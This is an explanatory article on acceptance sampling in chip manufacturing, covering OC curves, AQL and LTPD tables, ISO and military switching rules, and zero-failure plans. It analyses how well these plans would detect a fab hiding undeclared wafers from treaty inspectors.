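# Industrial acceptance sampling in semiconductor quality control and its limits against a deliberate cheat

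## How a sample can judge a lot, and what random selection protects against

In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of failures. Makers of telephone equipment, ammunition and nuclear reactor parts have relied on it. Semiconductor factories (fabs) use it for wafers (the thin silicon discs that carry the chips) and for finished chips.

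Acceptance sampling was developed to deal with accidents, such as a worn tool or a contaminated chemical. It is less clear what it can do against a producer who deliberately puts the wrong thing in the batch. This would matter if states agreed to limit what fabs may produce and sent inspectors to check. The inspectors would want to know whether the wafers a fab made are the ones it declared. A wafer carrying some other product would count as undeclared even if every chip on it worked.

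### Why buyers sample

*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three reasons for testing a sample instead of everything: the test destroys the item, full inspection costs too much, or it takes too long. Its example is wartime bullets, where firing every bullet to test it would leave none to ship, but testing none could let duds reach the battlefield.

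Testing every item does not guarantee that all the bad ones are found, either. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for buying reactor components, cites studies in which inspecting every item, under the best conditions, was only 85 to 95 percent effective at separating bad product from good.

The mathematics of acceptance sampling came from the telephone industry. Harold Dodge spent four decades in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, according to the American Society for Quality's biography *Harold F. Dodge*. Harry Romig joined the laboratories in 1926 and reported to him. The Bell System had the central ideas by 1924, so NIST gives too late a date when it credits the US military with the first use, on bullets in the Second World War. Dodge and Romig published the ideas in 1929 in *A Method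 of Sampling Inspection*, which set out to find the cheapest inspection that still gives the buyer a stated degree of protection.

### Plans, curves and two kinds of risk

A lot is a batch of items that the inspector judges together. In a fab, it is usually 25 wafers that go through the process as a group. Under a sampling plan, written (n, c), the inspector tests n items drawn at random and accepts the lot if at most c of them fail, where c is called the acceptance number. Under the plan (50, 2), for instance, the inspector tests 50 items and rejects the lot if three or more fail.

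Any plan will sometimes pass a bad lot and sometimes fail a good one. The plan's operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, shows the probability of acceptance for each true share of bad items in the lot. It starts at 100% for a perfect lot and slopes down as lots get worse. Ideally it would drop straight from 100% to zero at the limit between good and bad lots, but no sample can achieve that. Raising n makes the curve steeper. Raising c shifts it to the right, so worse lots get through.

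Sellers and buyers care about different ends of this curve. Sellers look to the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst long-run average quality that a buyer tolerates from a continuing series of lots. The producer's risk is the chance that the inspector rejects a lot whose quality is exactly at the AQL, and it is customarily 5%, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Buyers look to the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), the share of defective items at which a plan accepts a lot only 10% of the time. That 10% is the consumer's risk.

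The most widely used tables, including those in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) from ISO, the international standards body, index their plans by AQL and include rules for tightening or relaxing inspection as results accumulate. ISO intends its tables for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. Someone judging a single lot has to look at the plan's LTPD.

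Plans that give the buyer the same protection can differ widely in how often they reject a producer's good lots. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, considered lots of 1,000 pieces with an LTPD of 3%. A sample of 75 with no failures allowed meets that requirement, as does a sample of 170 with two allowed. If the producer's process normally turns out 0.45% bad pieces, well inside the limit, the first plan rejects 28.7% of lots and the second rejects 4.2%. Under the Bell procedure, every remaining piece in a rejected lot was inspected, so the plan with the smaller sample required more inspection overall, averaging 340 pieces per lot against 205. Acceptance numbers above zero exist largely to keep an honest producer's lots from being rejected over a few stray defects.

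Dodge and Romig's 1929 paper defines the consumer's risk as the chance that a bad lot passes, given that one is submitted. A buyer would rather have a guarantee that no more than some proportion of the delivered lots will be bad, but that proportion depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which the buyer does not control and may not know. Dodge and Romig therefore left the producer's behaviour out of the definition. This matters a great deal when the producer may be dishonest, because the consumer's risk requires no assumption about the producer's record, habits or good faith. It does require a random sample and a test that detects bad items.

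### Twenty undeclared wafers in a thousand

Suppose a fab declares 1,000 wafers of the same product, in 40 lots of 25, but 20 of the wafers carry something else. An inspector ignores the lot boundaries, draws 45 wafers at random from the whole thousand and applies the plan (45, 0), which rejects the declaration if the sample contains even one undeclared wafer. How often will the sample miss all 20?

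Write N for the size of the population, D for the number of bad items in it, and n and c for the plan. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, and a random draw makes them all equally likely. The probability of acceptance is the share of those samples that contain c or fewer bad items:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric formula. Each term counts the ways of picking i of the D bad items and filling the rest of the sample with good ones. With c = 0 only one term survives, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. Imagine that the inspector has already fixed which 45 positions to test, and place the undeclared wafers one at a time. The first lands outside the sample with probability 955/1000. If it does, 999 positions remain, 954 of them outside the sample, so the second escapes with probability 954/999.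 The last of the 20 escapes with probability 936/981. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives

$$\frac{955}{1000}\times\frac{954}{999}\times\cdots\times\frac{936}{981} = 0.3946$$

The inspector misses all 20 wafers 39.5% of the time, so the detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one, is 60.5%. This is one point on the plan's OC curve. The table gives some others, next to the approximation that textbooks often use instead.

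| Undeclared wafers among 1,000 | Chance that 45 random wafers include none (exact) | Binomial approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 40.3% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The miss rate first drops below 10% at 49 undeclared wafers, so the plan's LTPD is about 4.9%. In ordinary quality control, the plan would be harsh on the producer, since a population with 1% accidental defects would fail 37% of the time. This matters much less in a treaty inspection, because an honest fab has no undeclared wafers and will pass every time, as long as the test never mistakes a declared wafer for an undeclared one.

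The figures also assume, as Dodge and Romig's tables do, that the test never misses. If it detects an undeclared wafer only 90% of the time, in the middle of the range the Atomic Energy Commission quoted for inspecting ordinary goods, the chance of missing all 20 rises from 39.5% to 43.4%.

The approximation in the last column is the binomial formula, which treats each draw as an independent trial with probability p of hitting a bad item:

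$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

For the running example, the binomial formula gives 0.98 to the power 45, or 40.3%. The hypergeometric formula applies to a single finite population with a definite number of bad items. The binomial formula applies to a stream of lots from a process in statistical control, meaning that each item is bad with the same probability, independently of the others. It also approximates the result for a single lot when the sample is a small part of the lot. In an Atomic Energy Commission example, with a sample of 20 from 1,000 items of which 5% are bad, the hypergeometric formula gives 0.355 and the binomial formula gives 0.358.

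The approximation breaks down when the sample is a large fraction of the lot. Suppose an inspector tests 20 wafers from a lot of 25 that contains one undeclared wafer. The inspector misses it only if it is among the five untested wafers, a 20% chance, but the binomial formula gives 44%. Dodge and Romig, who had to do these calculations without machines, noticed that swapping the roles of the sample and the bad items gives a better approximation. In the running example, that means raising 0.955 to the power 20, which gives 39.8%.

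The hypergeometric formula applies to concealed wafers, because somebody chose how many to hide rather than a stable random process producing the number. The binomial with c = 0 is still safe for the inspector to use, because it slightly overstates the chance of a miss.

The size of the population barely affects the chance of catching a given share of undeclared wafers. If 2% are undeclared, a sample of 45 misses them all about 40% of the time, whether the population holds a thousand wafers or a million. But a cheat may need a fixed number of wafers, not a fixed share. Twenty hidden wafers are 2% of a thousand but only 0.2% of 10,000, where a sample of 45 misses them all 91% of the time.

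### What the random draw does

The calculation used the number of undeclared wafers but not their location. The fab may put all 20 in one lot, scatter them across 20 lots, or hide them at the bottom of every carrier. Each arrangement leaves the same number of possible samples that miss them, and the inspector is equally likely to draw any possible sample, so the fab gains nothing by choosing where to hide them. Dodge and Romig also asked that each lot be homogeneous, made of pieces produced under the same essential conditions. This is good practice for sorting lots by quality, but the miss rate of a truly random draw does not depend on it.

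All of this depends on a strict meaning of random. Dodge and Romig described random selection as numbering identical chips to match the pieces in the lot, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl, and drawing chips to identify the pieces to inspect. Every combination of 45 wafers then has the same chance of selection. The Atomic Energy Commission's definition is weaker because it requires only that each unit have an equal chance of selection, regardless of its quality. The difference rarely matters for accidental defects but can matter greatly when someone is cheating.

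Suppose the inspector saves trouble by picking two of the 40 lots at random and testing every wafer in them, 50 in total. Each wafer still has a one-in-twenty chance of being tested. But if the fab has put its 20 undeclared wafers in a single lot, the inspector misses them 95% of the time, compared with 35.5% for 50 wafers drawn individually. Sampling at a constant interval has the same weakness. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed inspectors to take, for example, every 63rd unit after a random start, provided the order of the units had nothing to do with their quality, but a cheat controls the order. If the inspector tests every 20th wafer, a fab that knows the interval can space its undeclared wafers 20 positions apart, and the inspector will find them from only one of the 20 possible starting points.

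The commission's standard also lists habits that bias a draw: taking units from the same position in each container, from the top layer of a stack, from only one machine, or because they look good or bad. The commission was concerned with accidental bias, but a dishonest producer could exploit any of these habits to keep units from being inspected. Random selection removes all of these opportunities.

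Some departures from a pure random draw are harmless. If the inspector takes one wafer from a random position in every lot, the fab's best response is to spread its 20 wafers over 20 different lots. The miss rate is then 44.2%, compared with 43.8% for 40 wafers drawn from the whole population. The protection comes from choosing the position at random, since an inspector who always took the wafer in the first slot would find nothing.

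A cheat can get past a sampling plan in five ways, the first four of which work even if the draw is perfectly random. First, it can stay under the plan's threshold, either by hiding so few wafers that the sample usually misses them or by exploiting an acceptance number above zero. The illustrative plan in the 1929 paper samples 130 items and accepts the lot if three or fewer are defective. If 20 wafers in a population of 1,000 were undeclared, this plan would select at least one of them 94% of the time but still accept the population 74% of the time. Second, the cheat can behave well until its record earns it lighter inspections, and then start cheating. Third, it can control what gets sampled, because the producer usually decides which wafers go into each lot and which are presented for inspection at all, and a wafer outside the population cannot be selected. Fourth, it can exploit what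 the test does not measure, since a test for faulty chips will pass an undeclared wafer whose chips all work. Fifth, it can interfere with the draw by learning the selection in advance, swapping wafers afterward, or doing the sampling itself, as suppliers commonly do in ordinary commerce.

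## How AQL tables and switching rules work

Most buyers who sample never use the hypergeometric formula. They look up a plan in printed tables, usually those of the international standard ISO 2859-1, which descend from the US military standard MIL-STD-105. The tables come with rules for making inspection stricter or lighter depending on the results of earlier lots. The buyer's protection depends on both the tables and the rules, and the rules only constrain a producer who expects to keep delivering.

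### From MIL-STD-105 to ISO 2859-1

The last military version, MIL-STD-105E, is the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). Inspection "by attributes" means that the inspector only records whether each item passes or fails, or counts its defects. The 1989 version replaced MIL-STD-105D, from 1963, and by then the department was wary of how people used its tables. It asked that military specifications not require AQLs or particular sampling plans, and added that the choice of an AQL gives a contractor no right to supply any defective unit. It also warned that the plans, whose lowest AQL is 0.01%, do not suit products with defect rates of a few parts per million.

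Two civilian standards contain the tables today, ISO 2859-1 and Z1.4, which is published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the American Society for Quality. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the 2003 edition of Z1.4, reaffirmed in 2018, is still in force, and a revision will follow ISO's. The first edition of ISO 2859-1, published in 1989, called the AQL the "acceptable quality level". The second edition, published in 1999, called it the "acceptance quality limit", which is less likely to suggest that quality as bad as the AQL is good enough.

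The third edition appeared in January 2026 and incorporates a 2001 correction and a 2011 amendment. Its main addition is a set of skip-lot procedures, under which a buyer inspects only some of a good producer's lots. ISO also replaced the printed OC curves for the individual plans with an annex on constructing the curves, and added a clause on inspection errors and an annex on constructing plans. Vandenbemden reports that the tables are easier to use.

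The loss of the printed curves mostly affects people with a single lot, because in the 1999 edition ISO strongly advised them to consult the curves before choosing a plan. They now have to draw the curve or use the tables of consumer's risk quality, which give the same information as the LTPD. ISO also seems to have narrowed the scope. In 1999 the schemes were "intended primarily" for a continuing series of lots, and buyers could also use the plans on isolated lots. In the final draft of the new edition, ISO omitted both the word "primarily" and that permission from the scope clause.

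### Looking up a plan

The buyer first chooses an inspection level, which sets how large the sample is for a given lot size. There are three general levels and four special ones, and level II is the usual choice. The first table in the standard turns the lot size and the level into a code letter. A lot of 1,000 items falls in the 501 to 1,200 range, which gets the letter J at level II, G at level I and K at level III. The special levels give smaller samples, for cases where the buyer can run only a few tests and will accept large risks.

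The code letter sets the sample size, which on normal inspection is 32 items for G, 80 for J and 125 for K. The buyer then finds the acceptance number where the row for J meets the column for the chosen AQL. The table below gives five plans from that row. Its last two columns come from the binomial formula, since the AQL concerns a running process and not one particular lot.

| AQL | Plan for letter J | Chance of accepting a lot from a process at the AQL | Share of bad items at which the plan accepts 10% of lots (LTPD) |
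|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | (80, 0) | 88.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.65% | (80, 1) | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| 1.0% | (80, 2) | 95.3% | 6.5% |
| 1.5% | (80, 3) | 96.7% | 8.2% |
| 2.5% | (80, 5) | 98.5% | 11.3% |

The LTPD is much higher than the AQL. A buyer who picks an AQL of 1.0% and judges a single lot has a plan that reliably stops only lots with 6.5% or more bad items. People often miss this. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, ANSI's web page introducing the standard, explains an AQL of 1% as allowing no more than one defective item in a lot of 100. No sampling plan could enforce that limit, and the plan (80, 2) accepts about 78% of lots from a process that makes 2% bad items. The chance of acceptance at the AQL also varies from plan to plan. At an AQL of 1.0%, the plan for lots of 51 to 90 items (13, 0) accepts 88% of lots at the AQL, while the plan for lots of 35,001 to 150,000 items (500, 10) accepts about 99%.

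Some cells of the table contain an arrow instead of a plan, and the user follows it to the nearest row that has one. For a fab's usual lot of 25 wafers, Level II gives the letter C and a sample of five. Five wafers are too few to check for 1% bad, so at an AQL of 1.0% the arrow leads to a sample of 13 with no failures allowed. An inspector who applied the table to each of the 40 lots in the running example would test 520 wafers, compared with 80 if the whole thousand were treated as a single lot.

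The larger effort would be very hard to evade. If the fab put its 20 undeclared wafers in 20 different lots, each lot would pass with probability 12/25, and the chance of all 20 passing would be less than one in a million. If it put all 20 in one lot, only five declared wafers would be left in that lot, so a sample of 13 would always include undeclared wafers. The inspector's definition of a lot therefore affects the result more than the choice between neighbouring AQLs.

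The standard also has double and multiple plans, which reach a decision in stages. Under a double plan for letter J, the inspector draws 50 items, accepts or rejects the lot if the result is clear, and otherwise draws 50 more. These plans need a smaller sample on average than single plans but take more administration. The designers matched their OC curves to those of the single plans as closely as they could, so a cheat faces much the same odds under all three types.

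### The switching rules

Inspection of a new producer starts on the normal plan. The results of successive lots then move it to a tightened or reduced plan, or stop it. Only the first inspection of each lot counts toward these changes, so a rejected lot that the producer sorts and resubmits is not counted again. The triggers below come from MIL-STD-105E.

| Switch | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer consecutive lots. |
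| Tightened to normal | The inspector accepts five consecutive lots. |
| Normal to reduced | The inspector has accepted the last ten lots on normal inspection; the defective items in their samples do not exceed a "limit number" from a separate table; production is steady; and reduced inspection is considered desirable. |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector rejects a lot, or accepts one with more defectives than the reduced acceptance number; or production becomes irregular or delayed; or other conditions call for it. |
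| Tightened to a stop | The inspector has rejected five lots in total while on tightened inspection. Sampling resumes, on the tightened plan, only after the producer has corrected the cause. |

For the lot of 1,000 and an AQL of 1.0%, normal inspection is (80, 2) and tightened inspection is (80, 1). Reduced inspection tests only 32 items. The 1989 version has a gap between the reduced plan's two limits, so the inspector accepts a lot with up to two failures, but two failures end reduced inspection starting with the next lot. ISO closed this gap in 1999 and introduced a new procedure for moving from normal to reduced inspection.

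Reduced inspection is quite hard to earn. At an AQL of 1.0%, samples of 80 from each of ten lots total 800 items, and the limit number is 4. A producer running exactly at the AQL would average eight defectives, so it would qualify only about 10% of the time. A producer running at 0.25% would qualify about 94% of the time.

Tightening can also take a while. The plan (80, 2) rejects about 22% of lots from a process running at twice the AQL, so two rejections within five lots take about 12 lots to occur, on average. A buyer who expects hundreds of lots can easily tolerate that delay.

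### What the rules achieve in the long run

Under the switching rules, the long-run share of lots that pass depends on the plans' OC curves and on how much time a producer spends on each plan. Brown and Rutemiller calculated this share in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, had complained that the rules were too severe on producers whose quality was acceptable.

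The calculation assumes that the process is in statistical control. Brown and Rutemiller modelled tightened and reduced inspection as Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and normal inspection as a slightly more general process. Under MIL-STD-105D, sampling stopped after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection. Brown and Rutemiller assumed that the next ten lots were rejected and fully inspected, and that normal sampling then resumed.

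The table below shows the effect of the switching rules for code letter K and an AQL of 0.4%, where the normal plan is (125, 1). The middle column gives the acceptance rate of that plan alone, calculated with the binomial formula, and the last column gives Brown and Rutemiller's result for the whole scheme.

| True share of bad items | Normal plan alone | Whole scheme in the long run |
|---|---|---|
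| 0.24% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.40% (the AQL) | 91.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.80% | 73.6% | 43.0% |
| 1.20% | 55.7% | 23.3% |

The switching rules provide a large part of the scheme's protection. A producer at twice the AQL gets nearly three-quarters of its lots past the normal plan but well under half past the whole scheme. The critics also had a point, since a producer exactly at the AQL has 14% of its lots rejected in the long run under the scheme, compared with 9% under the normal plan alone. This problem shrinks with larger samples. For letter N, with samples of 500, the scheme accepts 98.3% of lots at the AQL and only 13.3% at three times the AQL.

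Brown and Rutemiller also compared two sets of alternative rules. The Japanese Standards Association had added more limit numbers and also used them to govern the move to tightened inspection. Its rules did better than the American ones when buyers used all three kinds of inspection, but rejected more good lots when buyers used only normal and tightened inspection. Brown and Rutemiller's own proposal dropped limit numbers. When buyers used reduced inspection, it rejected fewer good lots than the military rules and accepted about as many bad ones or slightly more. For letter K, it accepted 87.0% of lots at the AQL, against 85.9% under the military rules. The Japanese rule of stopping inspection after five rejected lots on the tightened plan later appeared in the 1989 military standard.

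### Why the pressure fails on a cheat

All these results describe a producer whose process has a typical rate of bad items that it could reduce. ISO says the scheme is meant to get the producer to keep its average quality at least as good as the AQL, through the "economic and psychological pressure" of having lots rejected. It adds that the concept of an AQL applies only where there are rules for switching and stopping. ISO also explains that the decision on each lot rests implicitly on an estimate of the share of bad items in the process, so the inspector is using the lot to judge the process.

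A fab that hides undeclared wafers has no process of that kind. Someone decides to make 20 of them in a particular week, and an inspector can learn nothing about that decision from the other 980 wafers. If the inspector still treats the thousand wafers as one lot and uses the AQL tables, the hypergeometric formula gives the following chance that the 20 get through.

| Inspection | AQL 0.65% | AQL 1.0% |
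|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 86.8% (32 tested, up to 1 allowed) | 97.7% (32 tested, up to 2 allowed) |
| Normal | 51.5% (80 tested, up to 1 allowed) | 78.9% (80 tested, up to 2 allowed) |
| Tightened | 26.4% (125 tested, up to 1 allowed) | 51.5% (80 tested, up to 1 allowed) |

The plan (45, 0) from the running example missed the 20 wafers 39.5% of the time. Normal inspection at an AQL of 0.65% tests nearly twice as many wafers but accepts the lot 51.5% of the time, because it allows one failure. The sample contains no undeclared wafer in 18.6% of draws. In another 33.0%, the inspector finds exactly one and still accepts the lot. At an AQL of 1.0%, the inspector finds at least one undeclared wafer and still accepts the lot in 60% of draws.

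A treaty inspector who found an undeclared wafer would report it whatever the acceptance number, and so would in effect be using the plan (80, 0). This plan gives up the tolerance for stray defects that makes AQL plans fair to ordinary suppliers, but in a treaty inspection that tolerance would benefit only a cheat.

The switching rules would not help either, even when applied strictly. A fab could hide 20 undeclared wafers in every fifth 1,000-wafer lot and keep the others clean. Even if the inspector rejected every lot that contained them, inspection would not tighten, because that requires two rejections within five consecutive lots. The fab's average share of bad items would be 20 in 5,000, or 0.4%, which is better than either AQL, so it would count as a satisfactory supplier under the scheme.

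A commercial supplier and a cheat differ in what they stand to lose. In Brown and Rutemiller's example with letter K, a supplier whose lots are at twice the AQL has 57% of them rejected in the long run and, under ordinary commercial terms, has to sort or replace them. To offset this, its sloppy process has to keep saving money on every lot. The supplier also wants next year's orders. A cheat gets its whole gain when one batch passes, and any tighter inspection afterwards falls on wafers that comply anyway. If the batch is rejected, the standard's remedy is to re-examine the goods, remove the bad ones and, if the buyer agrees, submit the lot again. This is reasonable when the cause is a worn tool, but it would hardly deter a state that had decided to break an agreement.

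This argument weakens as the cheat has to hide more wafers. A fab that had to hide 20 wafers in each of ten lots would get all ten past normal inspection at an AQL of 1.0% only about 9% of the time. A large, lasting programme of concealment is exposed to repeated inspection much as a bad supplier is. The accumulated chance of detection and the consequences set by the agreement work against it, while the switching rules contribute very little and the AQL nothing.

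A "responsible authority" decides whether to switch to reduced inspection, and ISO allows this authority to be the buyer, an independent body or the producer itself. A commercial buyer can often accept the producer in this role, since the producer wants to keep the buyer's business, but an inspector checking a declaration could not.

### Limiting quality, the standard's answer for single lots

ISO has long known that people use AQL plans without the switching rules. *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 1995), India's unchanged adoption of the 1985 companion standard ISO 2859-2, opens with a list of "reasons or excuses" for doing so. Production may be intermittent, or the goods may come from a stockholder with no data on their source. Some industries consider their product too special for the standard plans. Others use the plans alone and wrongly claim the protection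 of the AQL.

Under ISO 2859-2, the buyer names a limiting quality instead of an AQL. This is the share of bad items at which a lot should have only a low chance of acceptance, usually below 10%. The tables then give a sample size and an acceptance number for the lot size. There are no inspection levels or switching rules, so past lots do not affect the plan. The 1985 edition had two procedures. Procedure A was for lots that both sides regarded as isolated. It used the hypergeometric formula and included zero-failure plans. Procedure B was for a producer with a continuing series whose customer saw only one lot, and it replaced zero-failure plans with inspection of every item. The current edition, from 2020, is for lots that both sides regard as isolated, and ISO lowered the smallest limiting quality in its tables from 0.5% to 0.05%.

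For lots of 501 to 1,200 items, the 2020 tables include the plans below. The chances of passing are for the fab's 1,000 wafers.

| Limiting quality | Plan | Chance that 20 undeclared wafers pass | Chance that 5 undeclared wafers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (80, 1) | 51.5% | 94.6% |
| 2% | (125, 0) | 6.7% | 51.2% |
| 1.25% | (170, 0) | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| 0.8% | (255, 0) | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| 0.5% | (380, 0) | under 0.01% | 9.1% |

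Twenty bad wafers in a thousand correspond to a limiting quality of 2%. Under the plan for that limit, the inspector tests 125 wafers instead of 80 and allows no failures, which cuts the cheat's chance of escaping detection from between 50% and 80% to about 7%. Most of the improvement comes from allowing no failures, since a sample of 80 with none allowed would miss the cheat only 18.6% of the time.

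The AQL tables also include the plan (125, 0), in the column for an AQL of 0.10%, and an inspector could take it from there. ISO advises very small AQLs for the most serious kinds of nonconformity. But the protection against a single hidden batch would still come from the sample size and the acceptance number of zero, and the AQL would describe an average that nobody was trying to control. The label could also mislead readers into thinking the inspection guarantees that no more than 0.10% of wafers are undeclared.

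Some of the advice in ISO 2859-2 also assumes good faith. In the 1985 edition, ISO recommended a limiting quality at least three times the quality the buyer wants, because a producer needs some margin to have its lots accepted. It also said that the buyer's knowledge of the supplier's quality system may play a major part in the decision on a single lot. Both make sense in commerce. But an inspector looking for undeclared wafers wants there to be none, so the threefold rule gives no usable number, and a well-run quality system would be no evidence that the declaration is true.

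The inspector has to get the limiting quality from a separate estimate of the smallest number of undeclared wafers that would matter. If that number is 20, testing one wafer in eight is enough. If it is five, the ISO plan requires testing 380 of the thousand wafers, and the fab would still escape detection about one time in eleven.

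## Zero-failure plans in chip qualification and lot acceptance

Chipmakers and their military customers mostly use plans in which a single failure rejects the lot, and they choose a plan by its LTPD. A plan written as 45/0 or 45(0) tests 45 devices and allows no failures. The same few sample sizes (22, 45, 76, 116 and 231) recur in purchase specifications and test reports.

### Why the industry left the AQL tables

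The Electronic Industries Association, a US trade body, explained its preference for zero-failure plans in EIA-584, a standard it issued in June 1991. The current version is SAE International's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2015). The association called plans that allow failures "no longer desirable". It said the emphasis had moved to the quality the customer receives, which depends on the LTPD, and that the industry now counted defects in parts per million (ppm) instead of percent. It intended the tables to supplement MIL-STD-105 and left out minor defects that hardly affect a product's use. A companion standard, EIA-585, also published by SAE International, covers isolated lots.

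Counting in ppm matters because a zero-failure plan is practical only for a producer with a very low defect rate. The main US military specification for chips, MIL-PRF-38535, shows the trade-off. Its current revision is *Integrated Circuits (Microcircuits) Manufacturing, General Specification for* (2022), from DLA Land and Maritime, the Pentagon agency that manages such documents. The four plans below all have an LTPD of 5%.

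| Failures allowed | Devices tested | Share of bad devices at which 95% of lots pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 77 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 105 | 0.78% |
| 3 | 132 | 1.0% |

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest devices, but the producer's quality has to be about nine times better than under the plan that allows three failures. If 0.46% of a process's devices were bad, the 45/0 plan would reject about 19% of its lots. At 100 ppm, it would reject fewer than one lot in 200, and allowing for stray failures would barely help the producer.

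The industry already had tables indexed by LTPD. The reference page *LTPD* reproduces one from two older military specifications, MIL-S-19500 and MIL-M-38510, with the same numbers and with rows for one to five failures. The table in MIL-PRF-38535 still has rows for up to 25 failures, and a manufacturer may choose among them, but most of the plans that buyers quote come from the top row, which allows zero failures.

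### Where 22, 45, 76, 116 and 231 come from

With no failures allowed, the binomial formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of bad devices in the lot. Setting this equal to the 10% that defines the LTPD and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(0.10)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 5%, this is 2.303 divided by 0.0513, or 44.9, which rounds up to 45. The table compares the formula with two published tables, the military one and the one in the 2009 edition of JESD47. JESD47 is the chip qualification standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body.

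| LTPD | Formula | Rounded up | Military table | JEDEC, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 5% | 44.9 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3% | 75.6 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 2% | 114.0 | 114 | 116 | 114 |
| 1% | 229.1 | 230 | 231 | 230 |

The military table differs slightly because, according to DLA Land and Maritime, it uses the Poisson approximation. This replaces ln(1 − p) with −p, so the sample size becomes 2.303/p. For 2% and 1%, that gives 115.1 and 230.3, which round up to 116 and 231. But the same formula would give 24 for 10% and 47 for 5%, where the military table has 22 and 45, so the table seems to mix the two methods. JEDEC uses another approximation, 2.303 × (1/p − 0.5) for zero failures, and notes that its samples are sometimes slightly smaller than the military ones. These differences matter little in practice, since a lot with 2% bad devices passes 9.6% of the time with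 a sample of 116 and 10.0% of the time with a sample of 114.

Lot size makes a bigger difference. The formula treats the lot as infinite, so it overstates the sample a small lot needs. The military specification therefore has separate tables, based on the hypergeometric formula, for lots of 200 or fewer. An LTPD of 5% requires testing 32 devices from a lot of 60, or 40 from a lot of 200.

These small-lot values are interpolated, and some imply a fractional number of defective devices. In DLA Land and Maritime's example, 12% of a lot of 20 is defective, which would be 2.4 devices. A cheat can only hide a whole number of wafers. In a fab lot of 25, an inspector needs to test 23 wafers to have a 90% chance of finding a single undeclared one, or 17 to have the same chance of finding at least one of two.

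### Inspection groups in the military specifications

MIL-PRF-38535 sorts tests into lettered groups, each with its own samples. A NASA comparison of this specification with AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for chips, lists a sample of 116 devices with no failures allowed for each set of electrical tests in group A, unless the manufacturer tests the whole lot. Group C is the life test, in which devices run for 1,000 hours at 125°C. The manufacturer tests 45 devices with no failures allowed, every three months unless there is a major change. For lots under 200, it tests five devices or 10% of the lot, whichever is greater. For a lot of 100, the sample would be ten devices, which corresponds to an LTPD of 20% in the military small-lot table.

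Samples can be much smaller when a test destroys devices. For total radiation dose, in group E, the manufacturer may test two devices per wafer, five per wafer lot or 22 per inspection lot, again with no failures allowed. A sample of two has an LTPD of 68%, so it is informative only if chips from the same wafer respond to radiation in much the same way. That is reasonable to assume because the whole wafer goes through the same process steps, but it would be a poor assumption about anything somebody had arranged on purpose.

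The specification for discrete devices, such as single transistors and diodes, uses the same top row of sample sizes. Under revision P, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, every lot goes through group A and B tests, while one successful group C test covers a whole family of structurally identical devices. A lot that permanently fails may not ship, and the manufacturer must remove its military marking within 30 days. DLA Land and Maritime's *Semiconductor Devices, General Specification for* (2021), which is revision R, replaced this text in July 2021.

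A lot can sometimes pass a "zero-failure" plan after one device fails. Under MIL-PRF-38535, the manufacturer may enlarge a failed sample once and move to a lower row of the table. If one device out of 45 fails, it can test 32 more, and the lot passes as 77/1 (77 devices, one failure) if all 32 survive. This second chance raises the probability of passing a lot with 5% bad devices from 10% to 14.5%.

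Infineon's *MIL-PRF-38535 Screening and Quality Conformance Inspection Requirements* has a similar rule for one of the chipmaker's inspections. The sample is 22 devices from a lot under 500 and 45 from a larger one. If one device fails, Infineon draws a second sample of the same size, and if more than one fails in all, it inspects the entire lot. In the running example of 1,000 wafers, 20 of them undeclared, this rule would pass the lot 54.5% of the time, against 39.5% for a strict 45/0 plan. The extra 15 percentage points are cases where the inspector finds an undeclared wafer in the first sample and the lot still passes.

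A lot can pass full inspection even when some of its devices are bad. For tests that do not destroy the device, the manufacturer may inspect the whole lot, which fails only if the share of bad devices exceeds the specified value. Under that general rule, if the manufacturer tested all 1,000 devices in a lot against a 2% limit and found 20 bad ones, the lot would pass. This does little harm to a buyer of working chips, as long as the manufacturer scraps the 20.

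The manufacturer also draws the samples. DLA Land and Maritime requires random selection but lets the manufacturer sample at regular intervals in continuous production, which a cheat who controls the order of production can exploit. It also lets manufacturers modify, substitute or drop tests when they have enough quality data. The system relies on DLA's audits of production lines and on a company officer's signature on a certificate of conformance.

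### Three lots of 77

The commercial counterpart is qualification, the set of tests that a new product, product family or changed process must pass before sales begin. The usual reference is JEDEC's JESD47, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*. The current version, revision M, replaced revision L in August 2025. The sample sizes below come from revisions G and K, so anyone applying them today should check them against revision M.

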